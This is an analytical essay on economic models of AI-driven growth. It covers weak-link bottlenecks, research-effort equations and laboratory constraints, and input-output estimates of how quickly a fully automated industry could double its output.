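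The argument therefore depends on whether any such work exists. As examples, Jones and Tonetti suggest helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. AI with good enough robots could rewire a building, and it might learn to calm a confused patient. Sport is different because spectators want to watch people.

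Restrepo thinks the economy can keep growing even if people still do some of the work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy, food, science and logistics, which has to expand or become enormously valuable for growth to continue, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and the arts, which can stay the same size without limiting growth. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Thompson and colleagues agree that growth doesn't require AI to do every job, as long as the jobs it can do are enough for output to keep rising. They add that scarce materials could also be bottlenecks, since automating labour doesn't remove a shortage of an element. They also think Restrepo's model ignores how people shift their spending towards things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer.

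### How quickly the weak links could go

Aghion, Jones and Jones suggested that AI may be the next phase of the automation that began with steam and electricity. If so, past automation is a guide to AI's effects. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation in the United States by asking an AI research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

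By one calculation, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already had, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. These numbers depend heavily on the AI tool's judgement. If the true rate of automation was half as high, machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

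They then simulated the future in two ways. In one version, automation continues as it has across private business. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The results are almost the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually be able to do all tasks or only 97% of them.

In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case in a later version of the paper.

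The slow version also shows that a long-run growth rate can reveal little about the coming decades. Its feedback has a combined strength of 0.95, just below the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. If the population grows by 1% a year, the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year, but reaching that rate would take far longer than a century. With a strength of 0.90, the eventual rate would be 9%. This difference in strength is well within the measurement uncertainty.

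Even in the fast version, machines take over human tasks fairly gradually. The computer industry automated about 4% of its remaining human tasks each year. At a constant 4%, people would still do half of today's human tasks 17 years from now. Automation speeds up during the simulation, but never so much that it resembles AI learning to do nearly all cognitive work within a few years. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

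*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the two groups' dispute to weak links. Yet the models agree more than the forecasts suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth accelerates once the vast majority of weak links are gone. They differ over how long that will take. The past pace of automation is good evidence on that question only if AI continues the same trend.

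Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the same uncertainty in terms of how complex human work is. They rank tasks by complexity and assume machines automate the simplest first. If complexity has no upper limit and enough very complex tasks exist, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a limit, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse. They add that wages can fall even earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the capital to employ them. A scarce resource that nobody can reproduce would make the fall worse. AGI, by definition, means there is a limit to the complexity of cognitive work, so anyone who expects AGI soon has already rejected the no-limit scenario for that kind of work.

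The lowest well-known estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. As Jones and Tonetti report, he calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or under 1% in total. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low estimates of AI's effects consider only the abilities of recent models, such as GPT-4 (2023). This assumption accounts for most of the gap between low and high estimates. An estimate of how much one generation of AI will raise productivity is very weak evidence about the effects of machines that can replace workers in general, and it can be correct even if explosive growth follows later.

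### Why GDP could grow slowly while energy soars

A string quartet needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two hundred years ago. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise leave for industries where productivity has improved, so concerts have become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. When people can't easily replace slow-growing services with cheap goods, they spend a growing share of their income on those services. The growth rate of the whole economy then drifts towards that of its slowest-growing part.

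Gross domestic product (GDP) reflects this shift because statisticians weight each good by what people spend on it. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed human work worth 5% of costs, if everything machines make, including energy, doubles every year, GDP grows by 90% in the first year, 37% in the fifth and less than 2% in the tenth. By then, machine-made goods have fallen from 95% of spending to about 2%. After thirty years, energy production has risen a billionfold but GDP only 20-fold, with the last twenty years of doubling adding less than 2% to GDP.

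The limits in the weak-links table therefore apply to the value of output, not its physical quantity. The calculation starts by assuming that machine-made output is unlimited, so the limits are not evidence against enormous energy production, though they are sometimes used that way. GDP could rise 20-fold while energy production rises a billionfold.

Since the early 1970s, computing power has risen enormously while American economic growth has stayed at around 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as noting that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. That rise is almost 27 doublings, close to the 30 that a billionfold rise in energy would take. It doesn't show that energy could grow as fast, because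 a chip can do more computing without using more material, whereas producing a billion times more energy would take a vast amount of equipment.

GDP also loses much of its meaning over changes this large. Trammell explained to Michael Trazzi, host of the podcast *The Inside View*, that statisticians measure real GDP by valuing goods from different years at the same prices. To value a new product, they might ask how many of last year's products people would accept in its place. This method fails over long periods, because perhaps no quantity of ancient Roman goods would be worth as much as one modern house with air conditioning. The result also depends on which prices statisticians use. At starting prices, GDP in the thirty-year example would rise nearly a billionfold instead of 20-fold.

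Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme case in which machines build more machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still need people. The stock of machines grows exponentially, while growth in consumption still depends on making people more productive. Such an economy could build power plants very quickly while most people's lives improved slowly.

How fast energy production can grow therefore depends on which jobs remain human. If only people could teach kindergarten, GDP would grow more slowly, but solar farms could still be built just as fast. Electrical work, another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, is a bigger problem for the energy claim. If every new solar farm needed human electricians, the growth of the energy supply would be limited by the number of electricians and how much each could connect.

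## How much technology more research effort could buy

The research loop in growth models depends on one number, *r*, which measures how strongly technology responds to research spending. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse split *r* into two parts and calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take about 600 times more research effort. They expect AI to provide far more than that.

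### The research equation

Their equation is a standard one in growth economics:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = α*S*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

The left side is the growth rate of technology, *A*, measured by total factor productivity. *S* is research effort, counted as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, and α is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. But researchers working at the same time often pursue the same idea, so MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75. A hundredfold rise in effort would then speed up progress only about 30-fold.

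The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2.4, then once technology has doubled, the same research effort makes it grow only about a fifth as fast.

Both values come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate β at 3.1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.75, duplication explains part of the decline in research productivity, and the estimate of β falls to 2.4.

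The equation should also reproduce ordinary growth. Technology grows at a steady rate only if rising effort offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. If λ is 0.75, β is 2.4 and research effort grows 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse take as normal. This isn't an independent test, because Bloom and colleagues estimated β from much the same growth rates.

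β also varies widely between fields. An earlier working version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* puts it at 0.2 for computer chips, between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, and 3.4 for the whole economy, which is slightly above the published figure. If λ is 1, a thousandfold increase in research would eventually multiply corn yields by only about three to five.

These values may underestimate what AI could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence from Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent crowding effect arises because the most capable people go into research first, so later recruits are weaker on average. Extra copies of an AI would be as capable as the first, so λ might be closer to 1 for AI researchers. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, more research would produce more inventions than the equation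 implies, though not necessarily more productivity.

### A century in a decade

For a century of progress to happen in ten years, technology has to grow by 12.5% a year instead of 1.25%. MacAskill and Moorhouse first suppose that this speed-up happens all at once. Because of crowding, a tenfold speed-up requires research effort to jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by 1.4<sup>10</sup>, or 29, bringing the total increase to a factor of about 620 (21.5 × 29).

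This figure is too low, because ten years of growth at 40% compounds to less than a hundred years at 4%. A century at 4% multiplies research effort about 50-fold, and the equation requires the same increase however quickly it happens. The total increase should therefore be about 1,100-fold. If effort rises steadily through the decade, with no jump at the start, it has to grow about 2,700-fold, slightly faster than doubling every year.

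These corrections are small compared with the growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort matches human research effort just as training runs stop getting larger, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Over the next ten years, algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient and the computing power available to run AI grows a thousandfold. Research effort therefore grows by a factor of 10 million, or about fivefold a year.

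They calculate that technology would then improve about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Calculating in yearly steps gives roughly that answer, but solving the equation exactly gives 33-fold, or about 280 years. In their aggressive scenario, effort rises 25-fold a year, or a hundred trillion-fold in total, and the exact solution gives about 660 years of progress.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a ten million-fold rise for the conservative scenario in its table, but ten billion-fold in a later passage. The second figure is probably a slip, because the components in the table multiply to ten million and the later passage matches the table on the aggressive scenario. The slip also appears in the web version. A ten billion-fold rise would give about 440 years of progress instead of 280.

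Both figures far exceed what a century of progress in a decade would require, but they also take the equation well outside the range of the data. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020. Nobody has observed a thousandfold rise in ten years, let alone a ten-million-fold one.

### Laboratories and waiting time

The calculation so far treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories, MacAskill and Moorhouse divide research effort into thinking, *C*, and physical inputs, *P*, such as equipment and manual work:

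*S* = *C*<sup>0.7</sup>*P*<sup>0.3</sup>

They choose 0.7 because labour receives about 70% of American research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, a tenfold speed-up needs an initial 80-fold increase in thinking instead of 21.5-fold, and thinking must then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. They allow for this by raising their requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The exact requirement, for steady growth without a jump, is about 80,000-fold. Their conservative forecast is 125 times that, so the claim still holds, but with a much smaller margin than "ten billion" implies.

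But this formula assumes enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) assumes that it can't. (He is not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.) In his model, research consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, like the weak links in an economy. He mostly uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and assumes that equipment and other non-labour costs make up a third of research spending.

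If all the machines that researchers already use, including telescopes and particle accelerators, became infinitely productive, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI would also have to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers do. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225-fold, still assuming infinitely productive machines.

In a more realistic scenario for superintelligence, AI does all the thinking at no cost, but physical research gets no cheaper. By Benjamin Jones's formula, the same budget would then produce progress nine times faster, partly because the money that now pays researchers could go to laboratories. Since ideas get harder to find, a decade of research would yield only about 40 years of progress on that budget and roughly a century on ten times as much. Research now takes about 3% of the economy, so the larger budget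 would equal about 30% of today's output, which is hard to imagine unless robots make laboratories much cheaper or the economy becomes much larger.

The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 is indirect, because it comes from a study by Ahmadpoor and Jones that compared different combinations of people, not people and machines, across hundreds of fields of science and technology. Benjamin Jones also gives an example from economics. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much.

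Philip Trammell, the economist who reviewed growth models with Korinek, suggested another version of the equation to MacAskill and Moorhouse. Researchers would start with the work that is easiest to divide up, so each additional researcher would help less. In his version, the growth rate of technology depends on the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds a fixed amount to the speed of progress, about 1.7 times today's speed, instead of multiplying it.

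A ten-million-fold increase in research effort would make progress 13 times as fast as it is today. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is then no longer clear, especially because this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The result is weaker than they suggest, because progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. The average speed over the ten years is about seven times today's, which gives 70 years of progress. Including the growing difficulty of finding ideas reduces that to about 40 years.

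The table shows how many years of ordinary progress each version gives in a decade if research effort grows at a steady rate.

| Total rise in AI research effort | Thinking only | 30% physical inputs, held fixed | Logarithmic | Logarithmic, with ideas getting harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 80 years | 45 years | 35 years | 25 years |
| 10,000-fold | 125 years | 70 years | 45 years | 30 years |
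| 10 million-fold (conservative) | 280 years | 170 years | 70 years | 40 years |
| 100 trillion-fold (aggressive) | 660 years | 430 years | 130 years | 55 years |

In the last column, even the aggressive scenario falls well short of a century of progress in a decade. The choice of equation therefore matters more than the difference between the two forecasts of AI effort. We can't tell from historical data which equation is right, because their predictions differ mainly at levels of effort that no one has tried.

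### Steps that have to happen in order

The logarithmic version is a simple way to represent a real obstacle, the waiting that extra research effort can't shorten. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many AI scientists analyse the results. If a twenty-year project includes four years of such waiting, unlimited thinking can make it at most five times faster. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time.

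Trammell (2026) develops this objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools like this parallelization technology. In his model, either the supply of researchers or the ability to divide and coordinate their work, whichever is scarcer, limits the research effort a society can use.

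If that ability improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. He expects this to bring a large one-time gain, but improving coordination further would itself take research. Copies of one model also tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

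AI research should be among the easiest fields to speed up, because its experiments run on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that a 1% rise in research effort eventually improves AI software by 1.2% to 1.9%, depending on the subfield. With any figure above 1%, software progress could accelerate without more hardware, if nothing else holds it back. The corresponding figure for the whole economy, λ/β, is about 0.3%.

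A shortage of computing power for experiments might slow AI's improvement of itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well thinking can replace experiments. The estimate depends on whether the model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the elasticity of substitution is about zero, so extra thinking adds little without more chips. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, AI could improve itself with much less extra computing power. Some research steps also simply take time, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that no direct evidence exists on how much they would slow progress.

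Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each team achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what team size the extra agents start to duplicate work, and how far that limit rises with better coordination tools.

### Replies to the laboratory objection

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies is that AI would choose experiments much better. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. This would surely help, because many experiments today turn out to be uninformative. But it would reduce the number of experiments needed more than the time each one takes, so it would help more with a shortage of equipment than with a five-year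 trial.

Another reply is that simulations could replace many experiments in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics, and that AI could learn more from existing data. One estimate is that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, did in one year what would have taken experimental methods 80 years. But AlphaFold learned from structures scientists had already measured in laboratories. In fields without such measurements, someone has to collect the data first.

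MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress in fields that need no laboratory could make up for slow progress in others. Benjamin Jones partly supports this, agreeing that superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously while helping drug development and particle physics much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a field's rapid progress may not raise productivity in proportion, because of Baumol's cost disease.

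Their strongest reply is that physical inputs needn't stay fixed. If laboratories were slowing research, people would have a strong reason to build more. Human workers would run the extra experiments under AI direction at first, and robots would do so later. If physical inputs grew as fast as thinking, the 30% share would no longer slow progress. But physical inputs would grow only as fast as industry could build equipment, and more equipment wouldn't shorten steps that have to happen in order.

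*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that companies can add computing power for artificial researchers much faster than universities can train human ones, but that this speeds up only the thinking. Whether experiments also get faster depends on the field.

A century of average progress in a decade therefore seems plausible if laboratories expand along with AI. The case for several centuries is much weaker, because thinking would have to substitute for equipment and time at levels of research effort far beyond any in history.

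### From years of progress to most technologies

Even several centuries of progress in a decade might not include most possible technologies. The research equation can't be used to settle this because it lets enough effort raise technology to any level, which gives unrealistic results for computer chips. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, a thousandfold increase in chip research would eventually put 10<sup>15</sup> times as many transistors on a chip. The largest chips already have more than 10<sup>11</sup>, so they would end up with thousands of times more transistors than atoms.

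*A* measures productivity, not the number of inventions, so a cheaper way to make cement could raise it more than a working starship would. Epoch AI similarly points out that if AGI raised world GDP a hundredfold, we still wouldn't know whether people could upload their brains or had spread to the stars. Nobody knows what share of possible technologies the conservative scenario's 33-fold rise in productivity would represent.

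*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) contains the best-known argument that civilisation will eventually discover nearly all possible technologies. Its technological completion conjecture holds that, unless research and development effectively cease, people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. These are capabilities such as curing a disease or reaching another star, so the conjecture doesn't require people to invent every possible machine that could do these things.

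Bostrom reasons that the order of discovery shouldn't matter in the long run. If researchers neglect a capability for a century, better tools and knowledge from other fields may make it achievable with little effort. The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability were too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or if people could develop some technology but never did, even though other research continued. It doesn't apply if a catastrophe or a lasting ban ends research early.

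The conjecture seems reasonable, but it includes no timescale. It would still be true if the last important capabilities took a million years to develop. To conclude that superintelligence would find most technologies within decades, one also needs to know how difficult the remaining ones are and how much of that difficulty comes from the thinking required.

In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed studying one technology at a time to produce such estimates. The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, in which people use known physics to work out detailed designs for machines that nobody can build yet. The engineer Eric Drexler called much the same method "theoretical applied science", and Bostrom recommends it as probably the best way to judge whether an imagined technology is possible.

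The Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky provides one of Epoch AI's examples of success. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, he showed that rockets could go fast enough for space travel. His equation, which ignores gravity and air resistance, is

Δ*v* = *v*<sub>e</sub> ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)

Here Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *v*<sub>e</sub> is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are its mass before and after it burns its fuel. To gain 8 km/s, about the speed of a low orbit, a rocket has to start out at six times its final mass if it burns liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust can reach about 4.5 km/s. With gunpowder, whose exhaust reaches roughly 1 km/s, the ratio is about 3,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel without knowing how to build the engine.

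The other example is the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed placing three satellites at fixed positions above the equator to relay radio, television and telephone signals around nearly the whole world. His proposal was about 19 years ahead of the technology. More recently, Armstrong and Sandberg combined a 1980s probe design with a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe.

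Epoch AI says that it selected its examples to illustrate its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Without a count of the failures, two famous successes can't show how reliable the method is. The successes also show only that the method can identify what is possible. Tsiolkovsky's equation didn't predict that reaching space would take 41 years, and the claim that most technologies could be discovered likewise lacks an estimate of how long AI would need.

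It may still be possible to set an upper limit on how long superintelligent AIs would take to develop a technology. Epoch AI suggests imagining a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could too. Smarter AIs might succeed even if the expert-level AIs failed, but studying the case would show which steps held them back. For a technology as large as a Dyson swarm, the slowest step could well be manufacturing the equipment, and the time that takes depends on how quickly factories can build more factories.

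## How fast an automated industry could copy itself: input-output estimates

If machines did all the work, industry could probably double its output about once a year using existing production methods. Davidson and Hadshar reached this estimate with a few lines of arithmetic in a rough research note published by Forethought in 2025. Binder reached it in 2026 from US government data on what each industry buys and what equipment it owns. His figures also suggest that energy production would take about four years to double the first time, and that oil would run short after about two doublings.

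### Davidson and Hadshar's arithmetic

In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, AI directs human workers. They estimate the increase in output by multiplying three gains: workers become about twice as productive, better organisation triples what firms produce, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to 10. Forethought suggests that physical output could rise tenfold within a few years. This estimate looks too high because it treats labour as the only limit. A steel mill that already runs day and night can't make ten times as much steel, however well AI directs its workers.

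For the second stage, autonomous robot factories, Davidson and Hadshar compare American manufacturers' output with their capital. In 2022 manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning sales minus the cost of purchased inputs, and used $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate they need about two years to produce as much as their capital is worth. The doubling time would be shorter, about 17 months, because new factories start producing before the two years are up. Allowing for 10% of the capital to wear out each year lengthens it to 22 months. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that superhuman management would let factories reproduce themselves two to four times faster, and conclude that a doubling would take a year or less. Nobody has measured that speedup, and without it their estimate is closer to two years.

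They also calculated how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best human workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months.

But a robot's $100,000 price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for about ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the price of each year's robots would have to cover a new factory, and the factory cost per robot would rise about tenfold. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would cost even more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one to two years. They then halve it, because AI would replace the engineers and managers who might account for half of a robot's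 cost. They are less confident in this result than in the first.

As a check, the paper notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years. This is weak evidence about a whole economy, because one product can grow quickly by drawing materials and power from other industries that hardly grow at all.

### Learning curves and the speed of small machines

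Costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience. In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, production had to double one to ten times to halve the cost of chemicals, and two to ten times to halve the cost of energy technologies. Across the whole economy, halving costs took about three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the cost of a robot halves, at which point the robot population would grow twice as fast.

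This greatly affects how long thirty doublings would take. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of output. All thirty would then take less than five years, instead of thirty years at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubled with every five doublings of output, they would take between seven and eight years.

No learning curve can continue indefinitely, as Davidson and Hadshar's extrapolation shows. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10<sup>14</sup> humanoid robots at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as the world has built so far. By the time that many had been built, the doubling time would have fallen to a few hours on their middle learning curve and, absurdly, to less than a second on their fastest.

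The extrapolation should also start from industry as a whole rather than from robots alone, because robots need mines, steel mills and power stations, and the world already has many of these. The same sunlight amounts to only about 500 times present energy use, so industry would double nine times before reaching that limit. On the middle curve, nine doublings would shorten the doubling time from a year to about six weeks.

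For the third stage, nanotechnology, Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit on doubling speed. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks under good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines able to rebuild a whole economy might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals show that complicated things can copy themselves that fast, but they don't have to make steel or computer chips, as an automated economy would.

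### From Leontief's tables to a growth rate

Comparing an industry's value added with its capital leaves out its suppliers. If factories double in number but power stations don't, the new factories stand idle. Estimating how fast the whole system can grow requires tracing every input back through the industries that make it.

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. As Binder recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

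The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. The calculation needs three matrices, or grids of numbers, with a row for each good and a column for each industry:

- *A* gives the goods an industry uses up to make a dollar of output, such as the electricity in a dollar of steel.
- *K* gives the equipment and buildings an industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year.
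- *D* gives the goods it needs each year to replace equipment that wears out.

Let *x* be the list of every industry's yearly output and *g* the growth rate. If households consume nothing and all industries grow at the same rate, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Industries use up *Ax* as inputs and *Dx* as replacements. Everything left over, *gKx*, becomes new equipment. Rearranging gives

*Mx* = (1/*g*)*x*, where *M* = (*I* − *A* − *D*)<sup>−1</sup>*K*

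and *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. *M* adds up all the capital that stands behind each product, including the capital of its suppliers and of their suppliers. An *x* that satisfies this equation is called an eigenvector of *M*: multiplying it by *M* changes its size but not its proportions. The factor by which its size changes is the eigenvalue, here 1/*g*. The largest eigenvalue belongs to the one mix of industries that can keep growing together, so the von Neumann growth rate is one divided by that eigenvalue.

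### An economy with two industries

Suppose an economy makes only energy and machines, and nothing wears out.

| | To make $1 of energy a year | To make $1 of machines a year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used up | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Machine parts used up | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Machines owned | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The first two rows are the matrix *A* = [[0.1, 0.2], [0.1, 0.2]]. Energy can't serve as equipment, so *K* = [[0, 0], [1, 0.5]]. The formula gives *M* = [[0.29, 0.14], [1.29, 0.64]], whose largest eigenvalue is 0.93. The growth rate is 1/0.93, or 1.08 a year, so output doubles every 7.7 months.

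This can be checked without matrices. The economy grows fastest when it makes $2 of energy for every $9 of machines a year. Making them uses up all the energy and $2 of machine parts, which leaves $7 of new machines. The two industries own $2 and $4.50 of machines, or $6.50 in total, so adding $7 a year is growth of 108% a year.

An economy that produces goods in the wrong proportions grows more slowly, even with the same technology. If it produced equal amounts of energy and machines, its stock of machines would grow by only 47% a year, and industry would have no use for 70% of the energy. The US economy has this problem on a large scale because most of it serves consumers.

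### Results for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applied the method to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables, the latest available in that much detail. He added public roads, water systems and power stations to the capital that private firms own, for a total of about $34 trillion. Machines that run more hours a week produce more with the same capital, so he calculated the growth rate at several levels of use.

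| Growth rate per year | Plants run as they do now | Around the clock, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Industry pays for robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining also needs twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction also takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People also consume much of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

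The middle column is probably the most useful, though Binder expects robots to need somewhat less downtime than that column allows for. A rate of 0.79 means doubling every 10.5 months, 0.59 every 14 months, and 0.32 every 26 months.

Replacing workers costs little in this calculation. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works nearly all the time. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he assumes the human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A server with eight AI chips would then replace about 130 workers and cost $425,000, including its share of a data centre. If those workers each earn $70,000 a year, the server pays for itself in under three weeks.

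By Binder's own figures, making robots and computing both ten times as expensive cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and raises the doubling time to 18 months. This contradicts his claim in his later article that even a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't affect growth significantly. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also uncertain by four orders of magnitude, so testing a tenfold increase doesn't cover the whole range.

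Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, equipment that sits unused for two years could have grown fivefold if put to work at once. Binder allows for this by multiplying the capital each industry needs by *e*<sup>*gτ*</sup>, where *g* is the growth rate and τ is the average delay in years. Because *g* appears on both sides of the equation, he repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing.

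The average delay is about half the construction time, since some materials arrive only at the end. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days. The table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. With a two-year average delay for buildings and none for equipment, the automated economy's growth falls from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, which is still more than ten times the present rate.

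The last row depends on how much people choose to save. Binder uses a standard formula from the economist Frank Ramsey:

growth rate = (*g* − ρ)/θ

Here *g* is the growth rate with full reinvestment, ρ is how much people discount the future each year, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table uses ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5. Estimates of θ mostly lie between 1 and 2.

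Competition could push saving higher than this formula implies. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, then after two years one that does so will have more than twice the output of one that reinvests half. A government that fears its neighbour might therefore give little weight to how much its citizens want to consume.

The results aren't specific to American industry. For 16 rich countries with usable data, Binder found growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, assuming that labour is free and plants run as they do now. The same, less detailed data give a rate of 0.54 for the United States, which is also the average. He couldn't find reliable data for China, which matters because so much of the world's manufacturing is there.

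### Methods that suit robots better

American factories use methods that made sense when labour was expensive and machines lasted for decades. Binder also calculated how fast an automated economy could grow if it instead chose afresh from the methods industry uses now or has used before. His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

| Production methods, with construction as fast as the best current practice | Growth rate per year |
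|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 |
| Without offices, driver's cabs and services for human workers | 0.88 |
| Also with better management, cheaper short-lived equipment and more labour in place of machines | 1.28 |
| The best methods from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, with most of these changes | 1.69 to 1.84 |

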